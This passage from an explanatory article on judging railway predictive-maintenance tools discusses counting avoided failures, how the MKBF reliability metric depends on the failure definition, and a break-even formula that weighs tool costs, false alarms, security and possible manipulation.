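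Even compared with three visits, the tool may still be useful because it may save the railway two visits per machine. But the operator should then count those saved visits as the benefit. Also claiming 40 avoided failures would count the same benefit twice.

Finding a fault prevents a failure only if someone repairs the fault. On 8 February 2026, a power outage stopped trains on JR East's Utsunomiya Line. The company reports that an inspection had found severe wear on a contact wire, but staff mistakenly planned to replace a parallel wire instead. Its monitoring system had also detected the wear, but the replacement plan did not reflect this. The monitoring system would have passed a test of detection alone. JR East has since told the people responsible for inspection and for construction planning to check each other's work against drawings.

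Operators can estimate avoided failures in three ways. A workshop can examine removed parts and record how worn they were. Operators can run the system silently, recording its predictions without acting on them, to see how many predicted faults become failures. For faults that threaten only minor delays, they could postpone the repair in a few randomly chosen cases and watch the machine closely. None of these methods gives an exact number, but all provide better evidence than a count of alarms.

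### What the reliability figure counts

Mean kilometres between failure (MKBF) is the distance trains run divided by the number of failures that count under the regulator's definition. Computer Weekly reports that Singapore's regulator sets a target of one million train-kilometres. A line whose trains run 10 million kilometres a year would just meet that target with 10 failures a year. This is the line described earlier, which would need 35 years of data on each side of the comparison to detect a 20% fall in failures.

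The definition of a failure can change the result as much as the tool does. Suppose a regulator counts only faults that delay trains by more than five minutes. A network runs 40 million kilometres a year and has 60 faults, 40 of which count, so its mean kilometres between failures (MKBF) is one million. If staff then restore service faster and bring 10 of those 40 delays below five minutes, the MKBF rises to 1.33 million. Passengers benefit from the shorter delays, but the equipment still has 60 faults and is no more reliable.

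A large improvement can also leave the MKBF unchanged. Cutting a two-hour stoppage to one hour halves the delay, but the stoppage still counts as one failure. A disruption as long as the six-day one on the East-West Line in 2024 would also count as one failure under a simple count. Time to restore service is a better measure for a tool that speeds up diagnosis. To assess a tool that predicts faults, the operator should count failures of the monitored equipment, including those too brief to affect the MKBF.

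The same improvement looks larger as a percentage rise in MKBF than as a percentage fall in failures. If failures fall by 20% over the same distance, MKBF rises by 25%, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. If failures halve, MKBF doubles. Both figures are correct, but readers can't directly compare one operator's rise in MKBF with another's fall in failures. Any evaluation should define its measure before the trial and recalculate earlier years if the regulator changes the definition.

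### Subtracting the costs

A measured gain is still gross. The operator has to subtract the cost of the software, the work that false alarms cause, security and the losses from any successful manipulation. For one year, the net benefit is

N = G − T − F − S − qL

Here G is the value of the failures avoided and the time saved, T is the cost of the tool, F is the cost of checking false alarms, S is the cost of security, q is the expected number of successful manipulations a year, and L is the average loss from each.

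Nobody has good data for q, given the lack of publicly confirmed attacks. The operator can avoid guessing by calculating the value at which the tool would just break even:

q* = (G − T − F − S) / L

In an invented example, the tool brings a railway gross savings of £1 million a year and costs £300,000. Its 520 false alarms take 390 crew hours, which cost £156,000 at £400 an hour. Security costs another £144,000, which leaves £400,000. If a manipulation costs £2 million on average, q* is 0.2, or one successful manipulation every five years. The managers then only have to judge whether attacks are likely to succeed more often than that.

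The answer depends heavily on the other figures. If the false-alarm rate is 3% instead of 1%, checking the alarms costs £468,000, and the tool breaks even at one manipulation about every 23 years. If the gross savings are half what the supplier claimed, the tool loses £100,000 a year even if nobody attacks it. For many operators, a careful trial will therefore matter more to the decision than a precise estimate of the threat.

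Some choices affect more than one term. Cutting inspections increases G, because crews have less routine work, but it also increases L, because faults go undetected for longer. An operator that reduced routine maintenance by the 37% that Hitachi reports should revise its estimate of L when it enters the saving.

The same method works for a single safeguard. One that costs £50,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents at least that much in expected losses each year. If the average loss is £2 million, it would have to prevent one successful manipulation every 40 years. A second sensor might also reduce false alarms, and could then pay for itself without stopping any attack.

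This formula works well for losses from delays and unnecessary repairs but poorly for accidents. An average can make a very rare derailment look like a modest yearly cost, and cheaper maintenance does not compensate people who might be injured. For wheel bearings and similar parts, the operator should compare costs only among tools that meet its safety requirements.
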